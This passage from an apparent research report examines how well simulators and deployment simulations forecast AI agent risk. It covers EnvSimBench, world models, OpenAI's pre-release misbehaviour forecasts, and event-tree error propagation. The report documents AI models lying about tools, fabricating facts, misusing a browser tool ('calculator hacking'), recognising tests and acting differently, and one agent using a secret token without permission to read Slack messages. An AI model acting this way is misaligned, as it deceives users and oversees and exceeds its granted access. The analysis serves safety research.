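Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, write the version with an explicit state as:

(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, c)

ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the tool call and c is the tool's code. The model f predicts the message ô and a list of changes Δ̂, and an ordinary program applies those changes to get the new state ŝ′. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the version based on history:

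W: (S₀, A₁, S′₁, …, Aₙ) → (S′ₙ, R′ₙ)

S₀ is the first observation, each A is an action and each S′ is a predicted response. R′ₙ is 1 if the agent has completed its task and 0 if not.

Learned simulators appeal to risk analysts partly because they save time. In their review of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues say an early emulator takes about 15 minutes for work that takes about 8 hours with a real sandbox. Learned simulators are also harmless to run, since an email to a simulated developer doesn't reach a real person. They can cover systems that nobody has rebuilt, such as another company's payment service. They would also be convenient to use with a driver, because their whole state is text and the driver can save a branch point by copying it.

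### ToolEmu

Li and colleagues credit ToolEmu, an emulator by Ruan and colleagues, with pioneering the approach. GPT-4 wrote the responses of 311 tools in 144 test cases, and a language model judged whether the agent had acted unsafely. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the flagged failures to be real-world risks.

The remaining 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that the reviewers did not confirm. Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of safe runs flagged by mistake. ToolEmu's safest agent had a 23.9% failure rate. At that rate, the judge would flag about 24 runs in 100, seven or eight of them by mistake. If the other 76 runs were safe, the judge would have flagged about 9% of the safe runs.

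An analyst who wanted a branch probability could use the confirmed share to correct the failure rate. This would lower the rate from 23.9% to about 16%, if the share is the same for this agent as for the others. Counting any failures that the judge missed would raise the estimate. Either way, the figures are outdated because GPT-4 is several generations old.

Li and colleagues note that an emulated environment has no mechanism for enforcing safety rules, and better models may not remove this problem. A real database rejects a wrong password every time, but a language model writing the database's responses may accept one because a successful login is also a plausible response.

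### Predicting changes of state

EnvSimBench tests language models as simulators rather than as agents. Liu and colleagues recorded tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds, along with the exact state before and after each call. They then gave seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the new state. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the recorded state exactly.

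| What the call does | Samples | Correct new state, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and changes nothing | 20 | 100% |
| Succeeds and changes nothing | 80 | 99–100% |
| Makes 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22–50% |
| Makes 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| Makes 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4–28% |

Overall, the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would have scored 25%, because that is the right answer in 100 of the 400 samples. The slight recovery in the last row probably doesn't reflect skill, because Liu and colleagues found that the large updates the models got right mostly repeated one simple change many times.

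The models predicted messages much better than states. In calls that changed the state, GLM-5 got 82% of the messages right but only 21% of the states. In calls with three or more changes, four of the models got the message exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. One common cause of a wrong state was that the model left out side effects.

In the database example, the simulator might correctly predict "1,150 customers deleted" but leave out the deletion of those customers' invoices. The agent would carry on as it would in reality, and a person reading the transcript would see nothing wrong. But a script that checks the invoices at the end would find them all in place and mark the run as harmless, which would change dᵢ from 1 to 0.

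The scoring is stricter than a risk analyst needs. Some state changes include a timestamp from the computer's clock, which no model could work out from its input, and a log entry that is a few seconds off would rarely affect the harm. All seven models also ran without extended reasoning, and stronger ones have come out since. The scores of 10–23% across all state-changing calls therefore probably underestimate how often a current simulator would be right about the harm.

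In another respect, the test favors the models, because they received the true state and the tool's code at every step. An analyst who had both could usually run the tool instead. Learned simulators would be most useful where the code is unavailable, and Liu and colleagues say that such environments need separate validation.

Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, specifically to predict new states, using 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. It predicted 45.3% of them correctly on the benchmark, slightly more than the best of the seven large models. It led by up to 10 percentage points on calls with one to four changes, but was no better on calls with five or more.

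### World models trained on recorded runs

Li, Wang and colleagues obtained far higher accuracy by training on the same environments that they tested. They had GPT-4o work through tasks in four text-based environments and recorded 40,000 to 70,000 runs in each, including the failed ones. For a fifth environment, a collection of tools, they used 160,000 existing single-step examples. They then trained two small open models to predict the next response. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

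| Environment | Exact next response | Consistency over whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (varied tools) | 48.9% | single steps only |

Consistency was measured by having an agent complete a task inside the world model and then replaying its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. The ratio stays above 0.9 in the three structured environments, which have a limited set of possible states. It drops in WebShop, where the world model has to invent search results for a large range of products.

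The 99.9% is consistent with EnvSimBench's low scores. In *From Word to World*, the "state" is the text the agent sees, so the accuracy is more comparable to EnvSimBench's score for messages than to its score for hidden changes. The world model had also been trained on thousands of runs in the same environment, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld it received a full description of the starting state. A company that wants this accuracy for its own database would need a similar number of recorded runs.

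A high consistency ratio can also hide an error that matters for risk. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo's replayed actions succeeded 36.6% of the time, almost the same as its 36.8% in the real environment, so the ratio was 0.99. But inside the world model, it appeared to succeed 50% of the time. A driver would have only the world model's result, so it would estimate a failure rate of 50% when the real rate was 63%.

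### Compounding errors

Small errors add up over a long run. If a simulator gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that n steps are all correct is pⁿ. A simulator that is 98% accurate at each step has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of getting 100 steps right. Its chance falls below half at 35 steps. For a 90% chance of getting all 100 right, it would need to be about 99.9% accurate at each step. The world model for ALFWorld comes close, with an 88% chance of 100 correct steps.

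This calculation can overstate the problem, because many errors are harmless. At TextWorld's 70.6%, the chance of ten exact responses in a row is 3%, but the replayed actions kept 92% of the agents' real success rate. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that different wordings can describe the same situation in TextWorld, so exact matching counts some correct predictions as errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting only "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant decision such as which plan looks safest. In an event tree, the equivalent would be an error that changes a branching condition, a branch probability or an end state.

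Real observations can also stop errors from building up. A safety monitor that predicts only the next step receives the actual outcome before it predicts again. A driver that simulates a whole accident has no real outcomes to correct it, so later predictions build on any mistaken response in the history, which makes further errors more likely.

The calculation understates the problem when errors are concentrated in rare failure states. Training data seldom contain these states, because most recorded runs are ordinary work. Suppose that 99% of the steps in a test are ordinary and the simulator gets 98.8% of them right. In the other 1%, something has gone wrong, such as an engineer revoking a password while the agent is still logged in, and the simulator is right only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 98%. A failure sequence may include five such steps in a row, and the chance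 that the simulator gets all five right is about 1 in 3,000, rather than the 90% one would calculate from its overall accuracy.

Searching for rare accidents could make this worse. Wang and colleagues report that a planner searching a world model for the best action tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. Similarly, an analyst who searches thousands of simulated branches for a disaster may mostly find simulator errors. Replaying the worst branches in a sandbox would catch some of these false alarms, but it would miss real disasters that the simulator had wrongly predicted would end harmlessly.

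### Forecasts several steps ahead

Language models that have not trained on an environment seem to lose accuracy quickly as the forecast gets longer. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on websites and desktop programs. When choosing which of two screens would follow an action, the models were right 77–86% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When they wrote the whole procedure for a task, only 50–65% of their plans matched the tutorial for that program. With retrieved tutorials to read, 85–95% matched. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the plans were also judged against tutorials.

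Mei and colleagues also let agents look ahead with a world model before choosing an action. Without tutorials, the agents' success rate stopped improving after two simulated steps, while with tutorials it peaked at about three. The tests were small, with 100 samples for the choice of screens and 40 for the procedures, and they used models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-VL). Tutorials may help less with accidents, since they mostly explain how to use a program correctly.

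Newer models have similar difficulty predicting risk. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether an action up to six steps later would break a safety rule. The models' accuracy often stayed fairly high, but their recall, the share of risky actions they flagged, often fell after the first step. Accuracy can hide these misses because most actions are safe. If 2% of actions are risky, a model that never warns is 98% accurate but has zero recall.

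Both studies somewhat understate how well a learned model would work in event trees. To look several steps ahead, the models had to predict both the agent's next actions and the environment's responses. A driver can run the real agent, so it needs a model only for the environment's responses. Even so, a useful forecast of two or three steps is short compared with the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack.

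Zhao and colleagues also used the predictions in a guardrail that blocks risky actions. In digital workflows, the guardrail improved the safety scores of all four agents they tested. For Qwen3.5-27B, the score rose from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they reversed the predictions, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky, the score rose further, to 90.1. But the agent's task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, so it probably broke fewer rules because it got so little done. A higher safety score is therefore poor evidence that the world model behind the guardrail is accurate. To judge its accuracy, analysts have to compare the predictions with what actually happened.

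The guardrail also used about six times as many tokens per task as the agent alone, because the world model checked each proposed action and the agent revised the blocked ones. An event tree would not need those revisions, but it would still need a model call for every simulated response.

### Comparison with RELAP's closures

RELAP5's closures are also fitted to data, so being fitted is not enough reason to reject a learned simulator. But in RELAP5, the conservation laws limit how far an error in a closure can spread. A language model that simulates a database has no such constraint, so it may report 1,150 deletions and later list 12,000 customers again, or let an agent read a file the agent has just deleted.

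It is also harder to tell when a learned simulator has left its tested range. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions under which it is valid, while a learned one relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. A program can check whether a branch's pressure and flow fall within the range of the experiments, but a new command may closely resemble the training data and still have a completely different effect.

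Analysts could borrow some of RELAP5's structure by letting the language model predict only what ordinary software cannot compute. A conventional program would hold the state, check passwords and permissions, and reject impossible changes. The language model would supply content such as a colleague's reply. EnvSimBench's Apply step does a little of this, since it leaves anything the model does not list as changed as it was. That step would not prevent the missing invoices in the earlier example, but a database rule that deletes invoices along with their customer would.

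The language model in the simulator should also differ from the one in the agent. Zhao and colleagues used the same model for both by default, which was reasonable for their comparison but would be risky in an event tree. If the agent wrongly treats a command as harmless, a simulator built on the same model may well predict a harmless result, and the tree would omit the accident.

Learned simulators are in one respect easier to validate than closures. Engineers needed special facilities to measure boiling and break flow, but a computer can run a database command thousands of times and record the exact result. However, this works only for software that analysts can run, which is where they least need a learned simulator. For another company's payment service, they would have only the responses in past logs, and few of those are likely to involve an agent using a password it was not meant to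 have.

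## Has a simulation of AI behaviour ever been checked against later events?

Simulations of single replies have been checked against later events. OpenAI simulated how new models would answer ChatGPT users and compared the simulated rates of bad behaviour with the rates after release. Most forecasts for the newest model were within a factor of two of the measured rates, but overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The simulations ended at the model's next reply, so they did not cover the consequences of that reply.

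### Replaying real conversations

The method is called deployment simulation, and it replays the openings of real conversations with an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
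2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A language model with fixed instructions, the grader, checks the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

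Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two cameras and then asked for current prices. The simulation keeps both requests and GPT-5.2's comparison, and has GPT-5.4 answer the request for prices. If the search tool fails and GPT-5.4 makes up a result, the grader should flag the reply as lying about tools.

The forecast assumes that r(X) ≈ r(X→Y), where r(X) is the rate of a behaviour when model X is in real use and r(X→Y) is the rate when X answers openings from model Y's traffic.

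The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 behaviours on the list were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

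The "later events" in this check are the grader's labels on later conversations. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast would still look accurate. For dishonesty, the grader also relies on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so the grader may miss more dishonesty in newer models.

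### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The April forecasts come close to what ONR calls a blind calculation, because the measured rates existed but the forecasters had not seen them. They are weaker than forecasts completed before release.

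They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that every rate stays the same as it was for GPT-5.2. The other takes a model's failure rate on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that earlier models had handled badly, and converts it into a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI has such prompts for only nine of the behaviours.

To score a forecast p for one behaviour, they used the number of sampled replies N and the number K that the grader flagged:

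score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. They averaged the scores over the behaviours and calculated how likely a lead at least as large as the simulation's would be if neither method were really better:

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecast | Against unchanged rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changing the simulation | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
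| After correcting errors in the comparison | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The improved simulation did beat the challenging prompts, but part of its lead came from a mistake that had weakened the prompts. Another mistake had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. The team found both mistakes after seeing the results, and Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, because publishing only the last would have hidden how much the result changed.

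### Successes

For disallowed content, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. In all 13 cases, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% figure to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

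Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so they indicated no direction of change, and the study counted this as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better, but by less than the scores of 92% and 54% suggest.

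The forecast and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and model. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. The correlation with GPT-5.4's published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are reused as the forecast. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the simulation can predict how a new model will differ from the old one.

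OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Many risk analysts would be happy with that accuracy, since experts who estimate AI risks often choose between bands that are each ten times as wide as the last.

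### Failures

A forecast is most useful when it warns of a large change. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate differed at least twofold from GPT-5.2's measured rate for five behaviours (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
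| Mentioning that it is being evaluated | 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate more than tripled and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. But fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common, although the simulation had predicted a large fall in both. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low. Before the team looked at the measured rates for GPT-5.4, it had only the first two columns, and they don't show which forecasts to trust.

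Three of these behaviours explain why the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation gained a lot on lying about tools but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Over the other 17 behaviours, the two methods scored almost the same. A slightly different list of behaviours could easily have reversed the result, so it does not prove that the simulation is useless, but the simulation has not yet passed a fairly easy test.

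Williams and colleagues also asked whether the simulation would reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and their audit, run in retrospect, would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was common in GPT-5.1. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. The team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

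### Environment and openings

A simulated rate can be wrong because the conversation openings are out of date, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own traffic. The total error is then a product:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

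The fraction in the left-hand brackets shows the effect of the openings, because both runs use the same model and environment. The fraction in the right-hand brackets shows the effect of the environment, because both runs use the same model and source of openings.

The openings alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for any behaviour. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The environment probably mattered so much partly because OpenAI had generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. The team suspects this was the main cause and says it has since fixed it. Another likely reason is that tools such as web search depend on things outside the conversation. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so even a small difference in how the tool worked could have changed the rate of hacking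 a lot. The openings mattered less, presumably because people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2.

The environment error is a model-form error, so replaying more conversations would not reduce it. OpenAI can estimate it before a release by comparing a simulation of the current model with that model's real traffic, but correcting for it is harder. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 and the measured rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's harassment forecast in the same proportion would have increased it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the measured 63.4. Correcting the sexual content forecast in the same way would have lowered it from 92 to about 81, further from the measured 110.

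The typical rate also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. They also warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

### Recognition of the simulation

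Models may behave differently when they notice a test, which gives deployment simulation a clear advantage over ordinary evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

The sorting was not very difficult. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

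A second measure is how often a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it. GPT-5.2 did this in 62–76% of runs in the alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

These results are for GPT-5.2 answering openings from its own chat traffic. When OpenAI later simulated Astra's work as a coding agent, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than from a flaw in the simulation.

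A reply to the forum post suggests that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. If so, a low average could mislead a risk analysis. Failure sequences contain many errors and surprises, so recognition may be concentrated in the branches an analyst wants to study.

### The tool simulator

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chat, because a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it might do the damage that the simulation was meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 write the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 runs in which GPT-5.4 had worked for OpenAI's own staff in Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The tool simulator had four aids:

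- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result, including temporary faults;
- a copy of the code from the time of the run, in which the simulator could execute commands that did not need a network;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by trying to tell the real version of a turn from a simulated one. It picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four; 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The tool simulator used the same model, so the judge may have missed mistakes typical of that model. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

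### Why passing as real is not enough

A simulated tool response can look real and still show the wrong outcome. If a simulated database accepts a password that the live one would reject, a judge could only guess which response was simulated, because both are ordinary. In principle, a tool simulator could score 50% in the judge's test with every outcome wrong, or fail it because of odd phrasing even though every outcome was right.

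The aids do more than improve the simulation's appearance. When the simulator runs a command in the copied code, the files actually change, much as they would in a sandbox. But Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new kind of accident would probably begin on such a path. Read-only access has a similar limit, because it can show which records a database holds but not what else would break if an agent deleted them.

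OpenAI found better evidence than the judge's test when GPT-5.4 redid its own coding work with simulated tools. Its rates of misbehaviour matched the real rates, though only just within the margin of error. This suggests that agents behave in much the same way with simulated tools as with real ones, but the comparison did not test whether the simulated systems ended up in the right state.

Williams and colleagues also published forecasts of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in Codex, but did not compare them with how GPT-5.5 later behaved. The checks against later events therefore cover only ordinary chat, where the consequences of a reply are hardest to trace. Coding agents' actions have the most direct consequences, but the only check for these agents compares GPT-5.4 with itself.

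### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI both made these forecasts and scored them. An outside group could repeat the simulation with public conversations, but it could not repeat the comparison with real use, because the conversations after release are private. That comparison would require OpenAI to publish the measured rates or let an auditor calculate them.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the OpenAI team, tried the method with public data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and about 95% were within a factor of 11. That is enough to separate common behaviours from rare ones but not to estimate a rate with any precision. In the main study's comparison, the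 average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations.

WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. This is a good sign for outside auditors, because the volunteers' conversations long predate the behaviour. The results were much worse for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, with errors that Sheahan and Carroll put at about 37 times those for the rest. That number must come from a different measure than their averages, but it makes sense that the errors were larger, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

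Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's private reasoning. When the grader did not see this reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found any fault in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Both rankings come from tests, so comparing them does not check either against later events. The agreement might mean only that both methods respond to a model's general quality.

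### What a dynamic event tree would still need

Deployment simulation could help estimate how often the initiating event of a tree occurs. In its simulation of Astra, OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra took such actions in 34 of 54,218 coding tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it without permission to read Slack messages as that service. This is very close to the example of the coding agent that finds an administrator's password, and a count of such cases would provide the estimate for that kind of work. In its account of the simulation, OpenAI gives no rate from real use for comparison and warns that the simulation does not directly measure the risk among outside customers.

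Deployment simulation does not provide the rest of the event tree, because it regenerates one turn and then stops, leaving no next state from which a driver could start new branches. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were estimating how often a reply is bad, whereas an event tree has to follow what happens after a bad reply.

The simulation also does not model elapsed time. The grader can detect that an agent used a token without permission, but not whether an engineer would have revoked the token within ten minutes. Without the time available to respond and the time a response requires, an analyst cannot calculate whether the response would come too late.

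The simulation also does not compute harm. The forecast counts any reply that the grader flags as help with a violent crime, whether the user is a novelist or is about to hurt someone. In an event tree, these would be different end states, with dᵢ = 0 for the novelist and dᵢ = 1 for the other user. To tell them apart, a simulator would have to include what the user does next, who else notices and whether anyone intervenes.

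OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for them. OpenAI still uses the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5, for example, estimates rates of disallowed content from conversations similar to real traffic.

Failures that develop over a long task are hard to find by replaying one turn at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI notes that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. Its response included monitoring entire runs, which an event tree would also have to represent.

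### Driving simulators

Simulators for self-driving cars are closer in form to plant codes, because they compute how a situation develops over time and whether it ends in a crash. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the estimated risk from n simulated drives as:

risk ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i is unsafe and 0 if safe, so f has the same role as dᵢ in a dynamic event tree. The drives come from a model of the car and a model of its surroundings. He and colleagues warn that both models differ from reality, so simulated tests may underestimate the risk. Testing on real roads removes the difference but is slow, expensive and dangerous.

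They also distinguish surroundings that do not depend on the car, such as the weather, from those that react to it, such as people. Deployment simulation handles the independent part better than a driving simulator could, because the openings come from real users and do not have to be modelled. But it stops before anyone reacts to the new model's reply. A driving simulator has to model how people react to the car, and a simulator that computes whether an engineer stops a coding agent in time would have to model how the engineer reacts to the agent.

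## What does an unvalidated simulator do to the risk number?

An unvalidated simulator can make a risk number wrong by a factor of ten or more without making it look any less certain. More runs narrow the statistical interval around the number but leave the simulator's error unchanged. A comparison between two designs can still be valid if the simulator is wrong about both to the same degree.

### Sampling error and model-form error

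Sampling error arises because analysts can run only a limited number of simulations. Suppose an agent leaves its permitted scope in 10% of real tasks but only 5% of simulated ones. If 100 runs produce five violations, the 95% interval is about 2% to 11%, which happens to include the true rate. If 100,000 runs produce 5,000 violations, the interval narrows to 4.9% to 5.1% and excludes the true rate, because more runs reduce sampling error but don't correct the simulator's bias.

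He and colleagues list the errors separately in an upper limit on the real risk:

risk ≤ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) + E_sampling + E_system + E_environment

The first term is the failure rate in n simulated runs. E_sampling is the gap between that rate and the rate the same simulator would give after infinitely many runs. E_system comes from differences between the simulated system and the real one, and E_environment comes from differences in their surroundings, which for an AI agent include databases, colleagues and customers. Only E_sampling shrinks as n grows. Analysts who run the real AI model can keep E_system small, unless the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. He and colleagues consider E_environment hard to measure because real surroundings vary in many ways at once.

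Fitting a simulator to more data does not remove model-form error either. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) gives an example in which the true curve levels off but the model can only grow exponentially. As data points are added, the uncertainty band narrows around a curve that still misses the data. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) uses the term "pseudo-true" for the parameter value such a fit settles on, which is the best value the wrong model allows.

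Analysts can try to estimate the simulator's error as a quantity of its own. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes a widely cited method by Kennedy and O'Hagan:

z(x) = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measured value under conditions x, y is the simulator's prediction with adjustable inputs θ, δ is the model-form error and ε is measurement noise. If analysts leave out δ, they often get biased values for θ, because fitting adjusts θ to compensate for faults in the simulator's structure.

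The method needs measurements taken under the conditions that matter, and AI developers have few such measurements. Even with them, θ and δ can be hard to tell apart. Suppose engineers take 25 minutes to revoke a password in drills but 10 minutes in the simulation. The simulated engineers may read alerts too quickly, which is an error in θ. Or the simulator may leave out a step, such as a manager's approval, which is an error in δ. Both explanations fit the drills, but they lead to different predictions if the company speeds up its approvals.

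### An invented AI tree

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's coding agents meet 1,000 situations a year in which they could exceed their permissions, for instance by finding an administrator's password. A simulator supplies the three conditional probabilities that lead from there to damage:

| | Simulated | True, if each probability is 3 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves its permitted scope | 0.02 | 0.06 |
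| Monitor misses it | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Damage precedes the human response | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Damaging events a year | 0.4 | 10.8 |

The company expects one damaging event every two and a half years but gets one about every five weeks. Each of the three probabilities is too low by a factor of 3, which many risk analysts would consider reasonably accurate, but their product is too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.

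The combined error is much smaller if the three errors are independent, because some will probably raise the estimate and others lower it. The errors multiply, so their logarithms add. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 3, or about 1.1, their sum has a standard deviation of √3 × 1.1, or about 1.9. That corresponds to a factor of e^1.9, or about 6.7, so the true figure would typically lie between 0.06 and 2.7 events a year.

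The gap between the two cases widens as sequences get longer. Over n steps, a shared factor-of-3 error grows to a factor of 3ⁿ, while independent errors of the same size typically combine to 3^√n. For six steps, the combined errors are factors of 729 and about 15. The growth is limited because no probability can exceed 1 and the company cannot have more damaging events than initiating events.

Shared error also raises the mean. Suppose the analysts think it equally likely that the simulator is right and that it is too low by a factor of 3. If this applies to each step independently, the mean is 3.2 events a year. If the simulator is either right about all three steps or too low for all three, the mean is (0.4 + 10.8)/2, or 5.6. The estimate for each step is the same in both cases. The NRC calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to account for it when they use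 the same data to quantify two or more events. It matters for decisions because many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines apply to the mean.

### One simulator behind every branch

In a conventional event tree, the probabilities often come from separate evidence, such as maintenance records for a pump and drills for a crew. A dynamic tree uses one simulator for every branch, so a single error in the simulator can affect every step.

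Suppose the sandbox is tidier than the company's real systems. Its tools rarely fail, its logs are short, and only one alert arrives at a time. The agent then meets fewer obstacles that might lead it to use the password. The monitor has less text to search, so it misses less, and the engineer has nothing else to deal with. The same tidiness makes all three probabilities too low. Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect on the first two, since a model may break fewer rules, and hide its violations less, when the situation looks like a test.

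Learned simulators can also cause shared errors. Wang and colleagues warn that when one model both predicts what will happen and judges the outcome, both functions can fail together because they share the same data. They write that a simulator is useful evidence about a system only if it is independent enough of that system and covers the conditions in which people will use it.

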